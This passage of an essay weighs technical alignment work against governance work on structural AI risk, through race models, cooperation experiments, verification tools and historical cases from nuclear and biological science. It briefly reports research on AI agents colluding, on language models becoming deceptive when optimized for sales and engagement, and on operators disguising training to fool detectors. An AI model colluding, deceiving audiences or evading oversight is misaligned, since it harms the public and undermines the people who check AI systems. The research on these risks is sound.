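Using a product is a strong assumption, since it makes each kind of work worthless without the other. *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay on the technical explanation site Arbital, argues that any solution needs both technical and social progress, but that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

The essay measures the technical problem by an efficiency gap, which is how much more cheaply or effectively an unsafe AI system does a job than the best safe one. If the gap is zero, nobody has to give anything up to be safe, and the most serious dangers disappear even in a badly coordinated world. If society could stop everybody from using unsafe systems, the size of the gap would not matter. Between those extremes, technical work and work on coordination depend on each other. According to the essay, society has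 a good chance of coping with a gap of 10 percent, perhaps through informal cooperation among researchers and mild regulation. It argues that society would probably fail to cope with a tenfold gap, because the few people who used unsafe systems would grow rich so much faster than everyone else. It estimates that a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply their share of influence by 30 to 1,000 in a decade.

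On this account, the value of institutional work rises and then falls as technical work improves. While safe systems are far less efficient than unsafe ones, better institutions may achieve little. Once researchers narrow that gap to a manageable size, modest institutions can be enough to handle the rest, and if researchers close it, institutions have less to do. The essay advises technical researchers to aim for safe systems with about 90 percent of the efficiency of unsafe ones, and treats the last 10 percent as less valuable. These figures are judgments, and the essay presents its model as crude.

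The model also covers only one structural problem, the temptation to use AI that does not do what its users want. Technical success can compensate for weak institutions in that case because it removes the temptation. But technical success would not prevent Byrnes's war between armies with obedient AI, so the case for specialization depends on someone else preventing it.

### Critch's objection

In every version of the example so far, alignment work either helps or does nothing. Casper warns that it also speeds up AI development, so it could reduce the structural total. If each technical researcher who stays with alignment also undoes one unit of structural work a year, the number of governance researchers needed to make full specialization the best choice rises from 50 to 100. The size of this side effect is again invented.

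In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that no one can judge technical safety work without considering who will use it. He says many technical people are looking for a field that is certain to help humanity, so that they don't have to think about corporate ethics or geopolitics. He argues that no such field exists, and that alignment and technical safety are no exception.

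Critch reasons that a technical advance changes what people can do, and that whether this makes the world safer depends on who receives it and how they use it. An AI system that obeys its user will also obey a user who wants help building a dangerous AI. Tools for seeing inside a model help developers understand what they are making, which can speed up a race between them. A truthful system gives true answers to people with bad plans. A researcher therefore cannot tell whether a result will help without a "social model," by which Critch means an account of how people, companies and governments will apply it.

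Like Casper, he thinks that alignment work almost always speeds up AI development, because companies quickly use advances in alignment to ship products and build better tools for their own programmers. He does not conclude that alignment work is harmful, because faster progress can sometimes be safer. For example, if advanced AI arrives late, it may suddenly have a large stock of computing power to use.

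*Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes one way that partial success in alignment could backfire. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful well before it becomes trustworthy, and the incentive to deploy it is huge. The speaker calls this stretch the "ditch of danger." If this description is right, whether an alignment result helps or harms could depend on whether the industry deploys whatever sells or waits until systems are trustworthy.

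One reader of Critch's post objected that it described the consequences of his own beliefs about AI, not an error in other people's reasoning. If you think humanity is much more likely to die because nobody could specify the right goal than because an AI obeyed the wrong people, then work on obedience helps on average, even if it speeds up AI, and you can do it without worrying about who will use it. Another commenter said that almost nothing people might do with AI would be as bad as a superintelligence out of control, but still expected most futures with controllable AI to end with humanity nearly extinct and a few people ruling over the rest.

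This objection weakens Critch's argument without refuting it. The belief that the wrong users are the smaller danger is already a crude social model. But if a crude model is enough, researchers don't each need to become experts on corporate behavior. A field could settle the question once, with help from people who study institutions, and its mathematicians could then return to their own work. That would still be a division of labor, though the mathematicians would have to revisit the question when the industry changed.

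Others looked for technical work that would be safe no matter who used it. One commenter proposed tests for dangerous capabilities and demonstrations that improve safety culture, such as BadLlama, which showed that the safeguards on Meta's Llama model could fail. Someone replied that these projects help because their results are public, and that a disreputable company could keep the same findings to itself and use them to get around the safeguards. Another commenter suggested aligning AI with human flourishing instead of with its user's wishes. Critch shared that goal but repeated that nobody could check whether such research would serve it without knowing how people would use the results.

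The most ambitious proposal was an AI that studies human values for itself and gradually corrects its understanding of them. If those values are objective facts, perhaps fixed by human evolution, the AI might reach the same conclusions no matter who built it. The commenter who suggested this admitted that it needed strong assumptions, and that most alignment techniques might produce considerably different results in North Korea and North America.

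A harder problem for Critch is that the knowledge he asks for may not exist. One reader doubted that anybody has a good social model of any technology, even in hindsight. If so, a technical researcher who tries to predict how companies will use a result may do little better than one who doesn't try. Critch offers no method and says he knows of no simple trick. A commenter who agreed with him still warned against treating possible misuse as an excuse to avoid alignment research, since advanced AI might then arrive with no good plan for aligning it. The same commenter thought that leaving each researcher to judge alone creates a bias, because optimists will do too much risky work and cautious people too little.

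Critch asks technical people to think about institutions when they choose a topic, decide whether to publish and pick an employer. This takes much less time than changing careers, and his argument does not imply that 40 percent of alignment researchers should move into governance. Technical researchers could get part of the answer from a governance researcher, as an engineer might consult a lawyer, but only if there are enough governance researchers to ask and some of them have studied what companies do with alignment results.

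## What mathematics and machine learning can do about structural risk

The division-of-labor defense assumes that technical researchers' skills are of little use on structural risk. Enough people have now applied those skills to the problem to check this assumption against their results. The defense is mainly about whether such work can change what companies and governments do. A mathematician may prove what happens in a model of a race, or an experimenter may find rules that make AI agents cooperate in a laboratory, without having that effect.

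### A race in which everyone cuts corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, to study several teams racing to build the first AI. The paper assumes that this AI would be very powerful, so each team badly wants to win.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by being less careful. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. As μ falls, the main way to win shifts from having more capability to taking fewer precautions.

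A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

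- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the team gains εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, which gives s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. When e = 1 and μ = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the chance is 80 percent.

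The model also shows why this risk is structural. If one of the two teams switched to total safety while its rival stayed at one half, the careful team would usually lose, and the chance of disaster would fall only from 50 to about 44 percent. With five teams, the same switch by one team would leave the chance at almost exactly 80 percent.

What the teams know about one another also matters. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners most. If everyone knows everything, safety depends on the gap between the best two teams, because the leader is only as careful as it can afford to be without losing to the runner-up. For μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

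| Enmity (e) | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More enmity makes the race more dangerous. Knowing about other teams' capabilities usually does too, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Adding teams also usually increases the danger, but going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent when each team knows only its own capability, μ = 5 and e = 0.5. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats four others. Sharing information can also reduce the danger when both μ and e are low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent if the teams know one another's.

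These percentages come from a model and are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues considered which of the model's quantities people could change. They thought that technology largely fixes how much skill matters, and that outsiders have limited control over what teams know. They had more hope of reducing enmity, by building trust or sharing discoveries, and of persuading teams to merge. The model shows why a merger would help but doesn't cover how to arrange one.

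Armstrong and colleagues published the paper in *AI & Society* in 2016, and others have since reused the model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applied it to a proposal that AI companies promise in advance to share extremely large profits. Carl Shulman worked on the original paper while he was a research fellow at MIRI, an early technical alignment organization. A review of MIRI's research in 2013 listed the paper under strategic and expository work. The reviewer wrote that such work usually teaches little, and that MIRI should be prepared for ten doctoral theses' worth of research to yield enough evidence to shift the odds on one important strategic question by a factor of two.

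### What economists added

Teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they can't respond when a rival shows restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead model two firms that keep developing until each decides to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone. While that risk is low compared with the profits from continuing, each firm continues whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other stops too.

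The outcome then depends on how quickly a firm finds out that its rival has stopped. If it finds out at once, the race goes no further than the point where a firm would want to stop even if its rival stood still, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If it finds out very slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

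This doesn't contradict the 2013 result, which was that firms may take more risks when they learn how capable their rivals are. Here they learn that their rivals have stopped, which can let them stop too. But when firms only partly trust each other to be rational, faster detection can tempt each of them to wait for the other to stop first.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier," or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two selfish firms would do this without a government making them. In their model, the firms can slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and danger arises when the leading firm gets ahead of it.

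As an invented example, suppose both firms' profits grow by 20 percent a year if they race and by 10 percent if they keep pace with safety research, and that racing carries a constant risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that the firms do better by keeping pace only if that risk is more than 10 percent a year. If it is 5 percent, both prefer to race, even though the rest of the world shares the risk. The model assumes that firms count only their own lost profits. Firms that also cared about other people's losses would find restraint easier.

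Fudenberg and Koh found that faster progress in safety research makes it easier for firms to hold back, so alignment researchers' technical work helps with this structural problem. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the maximum pace of AI development. They also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, which is a reason to want companies to be open about what they have built internally.

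So mathematics can help analyze races, or at least models of them. But Fudenberg and Koh are economists, and their work builds on decades of economic research on patent races. This supports another premise of the defense, that people in other fields are better equipped for this work. An alignment researcher who wanted to work on races would be joining an established field and might have little to add.

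Researchers are also applying race models more directly to policy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into several parts, estimates the size of each, and applies the results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September 2026. The estimates still depend on assumptions about how firms behave.

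### Do people race the way the models assume?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people competed in a race. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

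Before running the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They found no significant difference. People's general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

They also found that the 338 participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, that of being ahead or behind. Its p-value was 0.048 in one version of the analysis and 0.113 in another, and researchers usually want a value below 0.05. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, but every participant was in a race, so the experiment cannot show how much more safely people would have chosen without a rival.

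*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the game with leading language models and found that the models adopted extreme policies, while people's behavior varied more. Researchers studying races therefore cannot simply use language models as cheap substitutes for human participants.

### Teaching AI agents to cooperate

Machine learning researchers have more control when the players are AI systems. Critch and Krueger proposed a broad program of such work in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They grouped problems by how many people and how many AI systems take part. In "single/single" delegation, one person hands tasks to one system, and in "multi/multi" delegation, many people hand tasks to many systems. They questioned whether solving the single/single case was enough, and listed research directions for the other cases too.

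Another group of researchers works on cooperative AI, which aims to help AI agents cooperate when their goals partly conflict. This field is hard to place on either side of the division of labor. Allan Dafoe, one of the two political scientists who introduced the term "structural risk," was the first author of a 2021 *Nature* article that made the case for cooperative AI.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes three ways groups of AI agents can fail. They may share a goal but fail to coordinate, or have different goals and end up in conflict. They may also collude, cooperating when people don't want them to, as when sellers' agents keep prices high. According to the report, researchers have neglected these risks because groups of advanced agents are still rare and even single agents pose many unsolved problems. Most of the research directions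 it lists are technical, and it doesn't attribute the neglect to technical people lacking the skills.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to make AI agents cooperate. It had six language models play four games and told each model to maximize its own points. In one game, the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The other games involved trust, undercutting on price, and contributing to a shared fund.

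The models played the games without any extra rules and under several different ones:

- **Repetition:** a model faces the same partner again and remembers what happened.
- **Reputation:** partners change each round, but a model can see how its new partner has behaved. In a fuller version, it can also see the records of the partner's past partners.
- **Mediation:** models can let a third party choose for them, and they know its plan in advance.
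- **Contracts:** models can agree to pay one another depending on what each of them does.

The models themselves proposed mediators and contracts and voted on which to use. They made more than 50,000 decisions. The results below are on a scale where 0 percent is what players would earn if everyone defected and 100 percent is what they would earn if everyone cooperated.

| Rule | Average result |
|---|---|
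| None | 7% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% |
| Repetition | 59% |
| Mediation | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues had proved that repetition, the fuller version of reputation, mediation and contracts can all sustain full cooperation among rational, selfish players. The proof doesn't rule out a worse equilibrium in which everyone defects. The experiment was more informative for anyone designing a market for AI agents, who couldn't have predicted from the proof how much these rules would differ in practice.

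They also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned the most. Without any extra rule, this competition almost wiped out cooperation, and the average result fell to about 2 percent. With repetition, mediation or contracts, competition strengthened cooperation, and the average result rose to between 99 and 100 percent.

How far these results apply outside the game depends on who can impose the rules. The contracts in *CoopEval* worked because the game always carried out the payments. A company that runs a marketplace for AI agents could also require contracts and enforce payments, but nobody has that power over two rival governments. Repetition needs no enforcer, so it resembles international politics more closely, but it also did less well at first. Tewolde and colleagues warn that better cooperation among agents could include collusion that harms everyone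 else.

Machine learning experiments can also measure the damage that competition does. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimized language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14 percent more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5 percent increase in social media engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation. This happened even when the models were told to stay truthful. Real audiences may respond differently, but regulators could use experiments like this to test for the effects of market pressure. A company that fixed the problem alone might lose customers to rivals that didn't.

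### Tools for regulators and inspectors

Some technical work is meant for governments and other institutions to use. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. Stephen Casper, who complained that the safety community focuses too much on alignment, co-wrote the paper. Such work can show where new rules are needed, help officials choose between options, and make rules enforceable. For example, an outside auditor who can reliably test a model without seeing its inner workings can check whether a company has met a safety requirement.

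Reuel and colleagues list open problems and match them to readers' backgrounds, suggesting 24 problem areas for people in machine learning theory but only four for people in mathematics and statistics. Other problems require cryptographers, security experts or hardware engineers. The claim that "technical skills" are of little use is therefore too broad, because people with those skills have very different prospects. A machine learning researcher who studies model evaluation could move into this work easily, while a mathematician who studies idealized agents might need to retrain.

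The race models show why one of these problems, verification, is important. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they can't trust others to do the same, because a state that held back alone could end up at a strategic disadvantage. Seismologists worked on a similar problem for the nuclear test ban. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines ways to check where AI chips are, whether anyone is using known chips for a large training run, and whether a model's test results are authentic.

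Suppose an agreement banned large training runs but let companies keep running the models they already had. Inspectors would need to tell the two activities apart. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tried to do this by recording the power draw of one Nvidia H200, an AI chip, 10 million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI.

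Gargiulo and Kulp's software distinguished training from running a finished model, and from other computing, with 97 percent accuracy on models that were new to it. They then tried four ways of disguising training, as a cheating operator might. They hardened the detector against some disguises and tested it on one that was new to it. It caught at least 99 percent of the training for three of the four disguises.

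This is strong evidence about one chip in a laboratory, but a large data center has many thousands of chips, and a small error rate can matter a great deal at that scale. If the detector were wrong about 3 percent of innocent recordings, 10,000 of them would produce 300 false alarms. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) simulated five kinds of work that involved no training but had a similar pattern of power use, and the detection methods it tested mistook all five for training. Between tense rivals, a false accusation could wreck the agreement that the inspectors were trying to protect.

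Inspectors would probably combine several methods, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that it is largely unclear how to do this without creating new weaknesses. But the field is growing. The reference list of *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) includes several other 2026 papers on detecting hidden training, and a workshop on technical AI governance at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

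Verification tools such as power meters cannot make a government admit inspectors. Reuel and colleagues say that solving every problem on their list would not solve AI governance, and they warn against relying on technical fixes for social problems. Hardware that monitors AI companies might also let governments spy on people using their computers for legitimate purposes. Nor does verification address harms that break no rule, such as gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence to AI systems.

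Still, the lack of good tools may be one of the political obstacles. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement." If he meant that, better verification would remove a real obstacle, but companies that only use enforcement as an excuse will find another reason not to pause.

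In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that think the danger is small compared with their profits will race even when they can see everything their rivals do. Verification alone would not help in that case, though it could help a government enforce a limit that the firms didn't want.

### Tools for settling disagreements

People may also disagree about what they want from AI, and inspections can't resolve that disagreement. Critch and Krueger's 2020 agenda included AI-assisted deliberation as a research direction. The best-known attempt since then is the "Habermas Machine," which a team led by Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It uses language models to process the opinions of people who disagree, draft a statement the group might accept, and revise it in response to the group's criticism.

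An experiment with such a system can show whether people like its drafts and whether their opinions move closer together, but not whether a parliament would use it or whether companies would stick to a shared statement when doing so lost them money. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* cut corners because that improves their chance of winning, not because they misunderstand one another, so a better conversation would help only if it reduced their enmity or led to an enforceable agreement. In the model, when five teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, and μ = 2, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent. Nobody knows whether a deliberation tool could reduce enmity between rival companies or states.

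### Krueger's case for supporting governance

David Krueger thinks technical researchers should do far more of this kind of work. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the talk that described the "ditch of danger," he complains that almost all the technical safety work people usually discuss has other aims. His main reason is that safety from extinction is a common good. A company that makes its AI safer pays the full cost, while everyone on Earth shares the benefit.

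Krueger imagines earning a billion dollars from a system that has a one in a million chance of killing everybody. With about 8 billion people alive, that risk averages out to 8,000 deaths, but the company behind the system would bear hardly any of that harm. Krueger says he would like to think he would refuse, but he expects that if such systems existed, humanity would probably die out very quickly, presumably because many other people would accept.

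Keeping people involved in decisions also slows an organization down. People may take weeks to discuss results and decide what to do next, while an AI system could make the same decision in milliseconds. A company that insisted on human judgment would fall far behind one that let its AI improve itself without waiting for approval. Better alignment makes the faster option safer, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to pay for checking that it is safe enough.

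Krueger doubts that alignment would be enough even if it worked. If everybody woke up a thousand times smarter tomorrow, he argues, many people would probably start to exploit flaws in laws and norms that nobody is clever enough to exploit now. If only the head of one AI company became that much smarter, power would become extremely concentrated. He also wants safety researchers to learn from the AI ethics community, which he says has relevant expertise that his colleagues don't understand well.

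A skeptic can accept all of this and still doubt that technical people should do the work. Every team in the 2013 model could understand the paper and still cut corners, because in an equilibrium no team gains by changing course alone. To get out of it, somebody has to change the rewards or enforce an agreement, and that takes political power. Krueger's comparison with climate change seems to support the skeptic. He says there has been a scientific consensus on climate for about 40 years and tells his audience to "look at where we are." He means that AI safety is even further behind because it doesn't have a consensus yet, but the example also shows that governments can know about a danger for decades without doing enough about it.

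The skeptic is right that research is a long way from political change, and none of the models, experiments or tools described here has been shown to slow a real race. But a political scientist's article doesn't stop a race either, so this objection applies to research in general. Which experts would achieve more depends on the task. Economists are probably better at modeling races, and diplomats are certainly better at negotiating treaties. But neither group can build a detector for hidden training runs or find out which rules make AI agents cooperate, so the premise that technical skills are of little use is false for those tasks.

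The value of those jobs depends on politics that technical researchers don't control. Even a perfect detector is useless if no government ever wants an agreement. But a government that wants an agreement may not have time to wait for engineers to start from nothing. More than 1,300 computer scientists have signed an open letter asking the United States to support an international effort to develop such tools now.

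## Scientists and engineers who worked on the politics of their technologies

Other technical people faced dangerous races before AI researchers did. Since 1945, physicists, seismologists, biologists and computer scientists have tried to influence what governments did with technologies they understood better than politicians did. Some solved a technical problem that a political decision depended on, such as how to tell a bomb test from an earthquake. Others lent their reputations to a cause, or organized a campaign much as a trade union or a church might. The division-of-labor defense is about skills, so these cases don't all count equally against it. If a senator listens to a physicist because the physicist is famous, that influence is real, but it doesn't show that knowing physics helps with politics.

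### The atomic scientists

In June 1945, two months before the bombing of Hiroshima, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago sent the US government a secret report on the politics of atomic weapons. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote in *The Franck Report* that they did "not presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy." They wanted statesmen and international lawyers to study how to control the bomb, but they also offered their own analysis.

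Much of the Franck Report was about what people would now call structural risk. Franck and his colleagues argued that the United States could not make itself safe by building more bombs than anyone else, because a rival that expected to be outgunned would be tempted to strike first. They thought every country would want to prevent nuclear war and only mistrust stood in the way of an agreement. They expected a surprise attack on Japan to make other countries doubt American promises, so they proposed showing the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island.

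Knowing physics helped Franck and colleagues estimate how long the American lead would last. They knew that scientists abroad already understood the basic facts, so secrecy could not protect the lead for long, and they guessed that other nations might catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as many as twenty. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, although spies had helped.

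The report also suggested two ways to enforce an agreement. An international board could ration uranium ore, so that no country had enough to make bombs, but this would rule out nuclear power too. Or countries could mine as much as they liked while inspectors kept track of every pound. International inspectors now do something similar with nuclear material in civilian reactors and fuel plants.

Knowing physics helped less in judging whether a demonstration would win anyone's trust. Five days later, four other physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, gave the government different advice. The Scientific Panel (1945) recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it, but saw no acceptable alternative to using it directly against Japan. Like the first group, its members said they had no special competence in political problems, yet the two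 groups disagreed about the main political question. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki without first demonstrating the weapon.

The scientists had more success after the war. In October 1945, Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which would have put atomic energy under a commission of military and civilian experts and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison. As Garisto (2021) recounts in *December 1945*, scientists at the four main Manhattan Project sites sent representatives to Washington, where they met senators three times a week. The scientists wanted civilian control, less secrecy and international control of atomic weapons. President Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement in December, and Truman signed it the following August.

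Most of this was organizing. The scientists could explain what atomic energy was and how secrecy would damage research, but they went to a law professor, Edward Levi, for a legal argument. Their federation began with a small office and one secretary, but it had powerful allies, including the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large federation of labor unions, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The scientists disagreed about the May-Johnson bill, which Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence were all willing to accept, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

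Historians give the campaign a good deal of credit. Garisto quotes Donald Strickland calling it "the first large confrontation of scientists and politicians in American history." The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which draws on two standard histories, says the scientists particularly pushed the argument that the first bill gave the military too much power. But they got only one of the three things they wanted. The final law created a civilian commission but kept heavy secrecy, with a possible death sentence for passing on atomic secrets with intent to harm the United States.

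International control of atomic weapons failed altogether. In early 1946, Oppenheimer and a few others worked out a detailed plan for it. They used physics to separate the dangerous steps in making a bomb, which an international authority would own, from harmless work that countries could do themselves. Scientists generally backed the plan, and BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* reports that their new fame helped the message gain traction in the media and in government. Despite this support, the Soviet Union rejected the version that American negotiators presented. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, drew the lesson from this period that radical schemes for international control can win broad support.

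### Seismologists, Pugwash and the test ban

Experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to discuss how to enforce a ban on nuclear tests. Explosions in the atmosphere were fairly easy to detect, but a small underground test could look like one of the thousands of earthquakes each year. The experts concluded that about 170 monitoring posts on land could identify most underground explosions of 5 kilotons or more, roughly a third of the size of the Hiroshima bomb.

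At first, more research made a treaty harder to reach. American tests that autumn suggested that many more earthquakes recorded by the network would be mistaken for explosions than the experts had estimated. Then the physicist Albert Latter calculated that a country could weaken a bomb's seismic signal about 300 times by exploding it in a huge cavity. When the United States tried this in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966, the signal was about 70 times weaker. The two governments also argued over how many inspectors could visit Soviet territory, and the treaty they signed in 1963 let tests continue underground.

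The American government had responded to these doubts by spending much more on seismology. It paid for about 120 standard recording stations around the world, and researchers got better at telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, while most earthquakes happen when rock slides along a fault. An earthquake usually produces stronger surface waves than an explosion whose waves through the Earth's interior are equally strong, so researchers can identify most explosions by comparing the two types of wave.

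Seismologists also corrected a political accusation. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union had probably broken it. The mistake arose partly because Americans had learned to estimate the size of explosions at their own test site in Nevada. The hot rock deep below Nevada absorbs more of the signal than the colder rock below the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so an explosion of the same size looked bigger in Kazakhstan.

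A tenfold increase in explosive power adds only about 0.75 to the seismic magnitude, so a small error in magnitude causes a large error in the estimated power. If the difference in rock adds another 0.35 and nobody corrects for it, the estimate is too high by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9. A test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 440. Lynn Sykes and other seismologists argued that the Soviets had probably kept to the limit.

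In 1986 an American environmental group made its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences and placed seismometers near the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. Two years later the American and Soviet governments measured explosions at each other's test sites, and in 1990 the US Senate approved the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that contacts between scientists influenced Soviet policy on testing.

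Seismologists' work on detecting nuclear tests is the strongest historical evidence against the claim that technical skills are of little use on structural problems. Mutual suspicion kept the United States and the Soviet Union testing, and seismologists removed one reason for that suspicion, which diplomats could not have done themselves. But it took about thirty years, and better detection didn't make governments want a complete ban. The US Senate rejected one in 1999, and the treaty has never come into force, even though its monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. Researchers who now try to detect hidden AI training from a chip's power use could have the same limited success.

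The Pugwash conferences contributed to the test ban more indirectly. They grew out of a 1955 manifesto against nuclear war by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein. One of the main organizers was Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project when it became clear that Germany would not build a bomb. From 1957, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met at the conferences to discuss disarmament, while their governments had few other informal contacts.

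Some of their proposals were technical. In 1962, American and Soviet participants suggested using sealed, automatic seismic stations to get around the dispute over inspectors. Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December, but the two governments still could not agree on inspections. The meetings worked mostly because the scientists could discuss a subject they all knew as colleagues, and because their reputations gave them access to officials who trusted their reports.

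Rotblat and Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. How much credit they deserve for the 1963 treaty is hard to tell, because the Cuban missile crisis and public fear of radioactive fallout also pushed both leaders toward it. Evangelista gives them and similar groups considerable credit, especially for changing minds in Moscow, where a few well-placed scientists could reach the leadership directly.

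### What Asilomar left out

In the early 1970s, the biologist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a virus that might cause cancer into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, heard about the plan and helped persuade him to stop. Berg and other leading researchers then asked colleagues around the world to suspend the riskiest experiments of this kind. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, to decide how to resume them safely.

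They agreed to match precautions to risk, from ordinary care for harmless experiments to sealed laboratories for dangerous ones. They also agreed to use bacteria too weak to survive if they escaped, and Roy Curtiss's group later built such a strain. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the proposals into rules for the research it funded. It relaxed them over the next few years as the experiments turned out to be safer than people had feared.

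Politicians could have banned the experiments, but designing a bacterium that dies outside the laboratory took biologists' expertise. But the biologists also had help from lawyers, several of whom told the meeting that researchers and universities could be liable for accidents. Accounts of the conference describe this session as a shock that made strict rules easier to accept.

The organizers of the 1975 Asilomar conference kept biological weapons and the wider ethics of genetic engineering off the agenda. Paul Berg, one of the organizers, later defended the decision, arguing that the immediate question was whether the experiments were safe. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argues that by treating genetic engineering as a problem of laboratory hazards, scientists kept control of the decisions and avoided broader questions about who would use the technology and for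 what.

Weapons were the structural part of the problem, and better laboratory safety could do little about them. A treaty banning biological weapons came into force a month after the conference, but it had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union had signed it and was secretly building a large program to make weapons with genetic engineering. A session on weapons at Asilomar might not have changed that. Still, the case closely resembles the division of labor in AI, because scientists solved the part of the problem that suited their skills and left the rest to diplomats.

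Competition was also an easier problem at Asilomar than it is in AI. Few laboratories could do the work, hardly any companies had started selling products from it, and most of the American researchers depended on one public funder. A biologist who paused her work for a few months might lose a discovery to a rival, but was unlikely to lose a business worth billions of dollars.

### Computer scientists against government plans

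In 1985 David Parnas, an expert on software engineering, resigned from a panel advising the US government on its Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. The panel paid $1,000 a day, and Parnas had no general objection to military work. He resigned because he thought nobody could write the system's software in a way that gave people good reason to trust it, and he explained why in a series of short essays.

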